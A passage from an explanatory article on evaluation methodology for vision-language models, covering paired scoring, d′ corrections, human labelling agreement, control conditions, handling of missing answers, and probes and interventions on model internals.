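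These rates count any change, including one in the wrong direction. A model that gave the opposite of every correct answer in the table would make every required change but get every pair wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore measured direction separately in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026). They asked the same question about two tissue slides with opposite findings and, when a model's answers differed, checked whether each answer matched its slide. Random changes would be in the right direction half the time. If 54 of the first model's 60 changes were in the right direction, its paired score would be 54%.

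The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by computing the rate for x changes in n pairs as (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), so no changes in 40 pairs becomes 1.2%. This correction can't restore the information lost when every model makes nearly all the required changes. In that case, d′ mostly reflects how rarely each model makes unwanted changes, as happened in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), and the test needs harder pairs.

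In practice, d′ isn't completely free of bias either. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether AI had written each text, after being told that it had written 20% or 80% of them. The stated percentage mainly moved the criterion, but d′ also changed reliably in 28 of 72 comparisons.

### When people disagree about the right reading

When no rule determines the answer, as with a duck-rabbit beside a pond, the researcher has to ask people.

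A different group of people should label the drawing in each context, because someone who sees it twice may guess what the experimenter wants. Suppose 18 of 20 people say "duck" when the drawing is beside a pond. Another 20 people see it beside a burrow, and 11 say "rabbit" while 9 say "duck". A majority vote would make the change required, although nearly half of the second group saw a duck. The researcher should call a change required only when, say, 80% of people agree in each context and the two readings differ, and must set that threshold before testing any model. Pictures that fall short can stay in the dataset as cases where either answer is acceptable, without counting toward either of the two rates.

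NaturalBench used a stricter filter, keeping a question only if two annotators agreed on an answer when "Unanswerable" was also an option. This works well for factual questions about photographs, but it would remove many of the ambiguous pictures needed to test how readings change.

Percentage agreement can look high for uninteresting reasons. While building GeoContext, Zhang and Wang had a person and a vision model check 429 photographs independently, and the two agreed on 80% of them. But both accepted most photographs, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

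κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.800 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.185,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Their disagreements also had recognizable causes. Of the 21 photographs that only the model rejected, 17 showed a street from inside a vehicle. The person accepted such photographs if the street was clear. A dataset that keeps only the majority answer loses this information. Keeping the count for every reading lets later researchers check whether a third of people also make a model's "mistake".

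A further group of people should also take the whole test, seeing each picture in several contexts, in random order and with other pictures in between. This measures how often people make the changes in the answer key and how often they make unwanted ones. If people make only 80% of the required changes, a model that makes 75% is doing quite well.

### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

A model may answer correctly without using the picture. Giving it the *context without the image* shows how often this happens. The model should then score 50% on the crossed puzzles, and any higher score means the wording or the comparison drawings give away the answer. NaturalBench trained GPT-3.5 on half of its questions and answers without the photographs, and the model still did no better than chance on the other half. The same training raised its scores well above chance on six older benchmarks.

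A blank image is a useful variant because the model still receives an image as usual. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 models on 129 slides of lymph nodes, asking about the spread of cancer. Most models gave the same answers whether they received the whole slide, the marked lesion or a blank image. Their accuracy alone would have suggested that they could read slides.

The *image without the context* gives the model's default reading. If a model labels a drawing a duck with no scene around it, the same label beside a pond is no evidence that the model used the pond. This baseline can also show that context makes answers worse. Zhang and Wang added true but vague hints such as "I took this photo near X", and one of their five models located the photographs less accurately with a hint than without.

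*Rewording* a question shows whether a model's answer depends on a preference for a particular word. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) asked eight open models whether two things in a photograph had the same colour or material, and then whether they were different. The answers contradicted each other on 31.4% of questions. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed but only 25.6% of those that matched. It still had the highest overall accuracy of the eight, 79.1%, because three quarters of the pairs differed.

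Reversing the question also helps to separate a bias against answering "yes" from real caution. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant "use it". A bias toward "no" explained most of the apparent caution in four of the 16 models tested. The other 12 stayed cautious under the reversed question.

*Repeated sampling* means making the same request several times, which keeps a researcher from mistaking chance for an effect of context. If a model picks one of two answers 85% of the time, two identical requests will get different answers 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). The 25% rate of unwanted changes in the worked case could therefore be entirely due to chance. The researcher should compare both rates with the rate of change between identical requests.

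In Farzulla's revised experiment, each image with a full set of answers gives 24 comparisons between roles, eight between wordings and eight between random seeds. Farzulla averages these within each image first, because the 40 comparisons of one photograph aren't independent.

Researchers should record missing answers separately. Otherwise a blank reply can be counted as a new reading, the error that inflated Farzulla's original result. Leaving blanks out can also mislead. Suppose a model gives two usable answers in 80 of 100 pairs that require a change, and changes its answer in 60 of those 80. Its rate is 75% of the usable pairs but 60% of all pairs, and the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on the missing answers. Researchers should report this range and check whether blanks are more common in some contexts. Counting blanks as errors, as *ICL-R* (2026) does in its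 paired scores, is reasonable when a user would need an answer.

Finally, *newly made images* prevent a model from recognizing a famous figure and repeating its published answer. Langenfeld and colleagues' side-swapping test could detect memorized labels, but new images also address a memorized rule. NaturalBench's method can produce new groups from any collection of captioned photographs, and Zhang and Wang's program can use street photographs taken after a chosen date.

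People still have to check the new pictures. Nine photographs in the GeoContext audit had GPS coordinates printed in the frame. The vision model flagged six and the human reviewer excluded eight, so neither check was enough by itself.

### What answers can't show about the inside of a model

A model could pass all these controls and still use a different rule from the one the researcher intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports examples from puzzles about coloured grids. In one puzzle, the correct answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the grid as numbers, instead chose the second smallest of the numbers that appeared least often, which happened to be correct.

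Asking for the rule as well as the answer exposes such cases. It can also reveal ability that the answers alone don't show. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. Similarly, in a test of crossing lines, a model might recognize that crossings split the lines but miscount the pieces. Its answer would then make it look as if the model had not changed its reading, although it had.

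A model's stated rule is only more text and may not describe what the network did. Researchers can learn more by splitting the task into steps. When Wu and Latecki asked their models to describe each object separately, the two descriptions implied the right answer for 66.3% of the comparisons that the models had got wrong. Cropping and enlarging the objects raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, while comparing the descriptions by a fixed rule raised it by 15.6 points. So most of these errors didn't happen because the models couldn't see the objects. But asking about one object separately may change how the model processes it, so the experiment can't prove that the model had the same information available when it compared the objects directly.

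Probes and interventions are worth adding when two explanations predict the same answers and it matters which is right, such as when the fixes would differ. For example, a model that does worse when the question comes before the image might be representing the image badly, or it might be failing to use the question when it answers. Probes in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* pointed to the second explanation.

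To test this, the researchers blocked the answer's direct attention to the question in Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the image came first but hardly changed when the question came first. This suggests that in the question-first order, the answer barely drew on the question directly. Blocking attention to an equal amount of other text had almost no effect in either order.

An intervention can also show that a mechanism matters without showing how to repair it. Vankadaru and DuTell found attention heads that help the model output the answer supported by the image. Disabling 20 of them reversed between 1.8% and 25.2% of the answers that had followed the image, depending on the model. Strengthening the heads corrected only 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the model's expectations instead.

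These methods need access to a model's internals, which the developers of most frontier models don't give, so Vankadaru and DuTell could run only the behavioural half of their study on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. When they cropped the picture to the unexpected object, the models kept the correct answer 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size.
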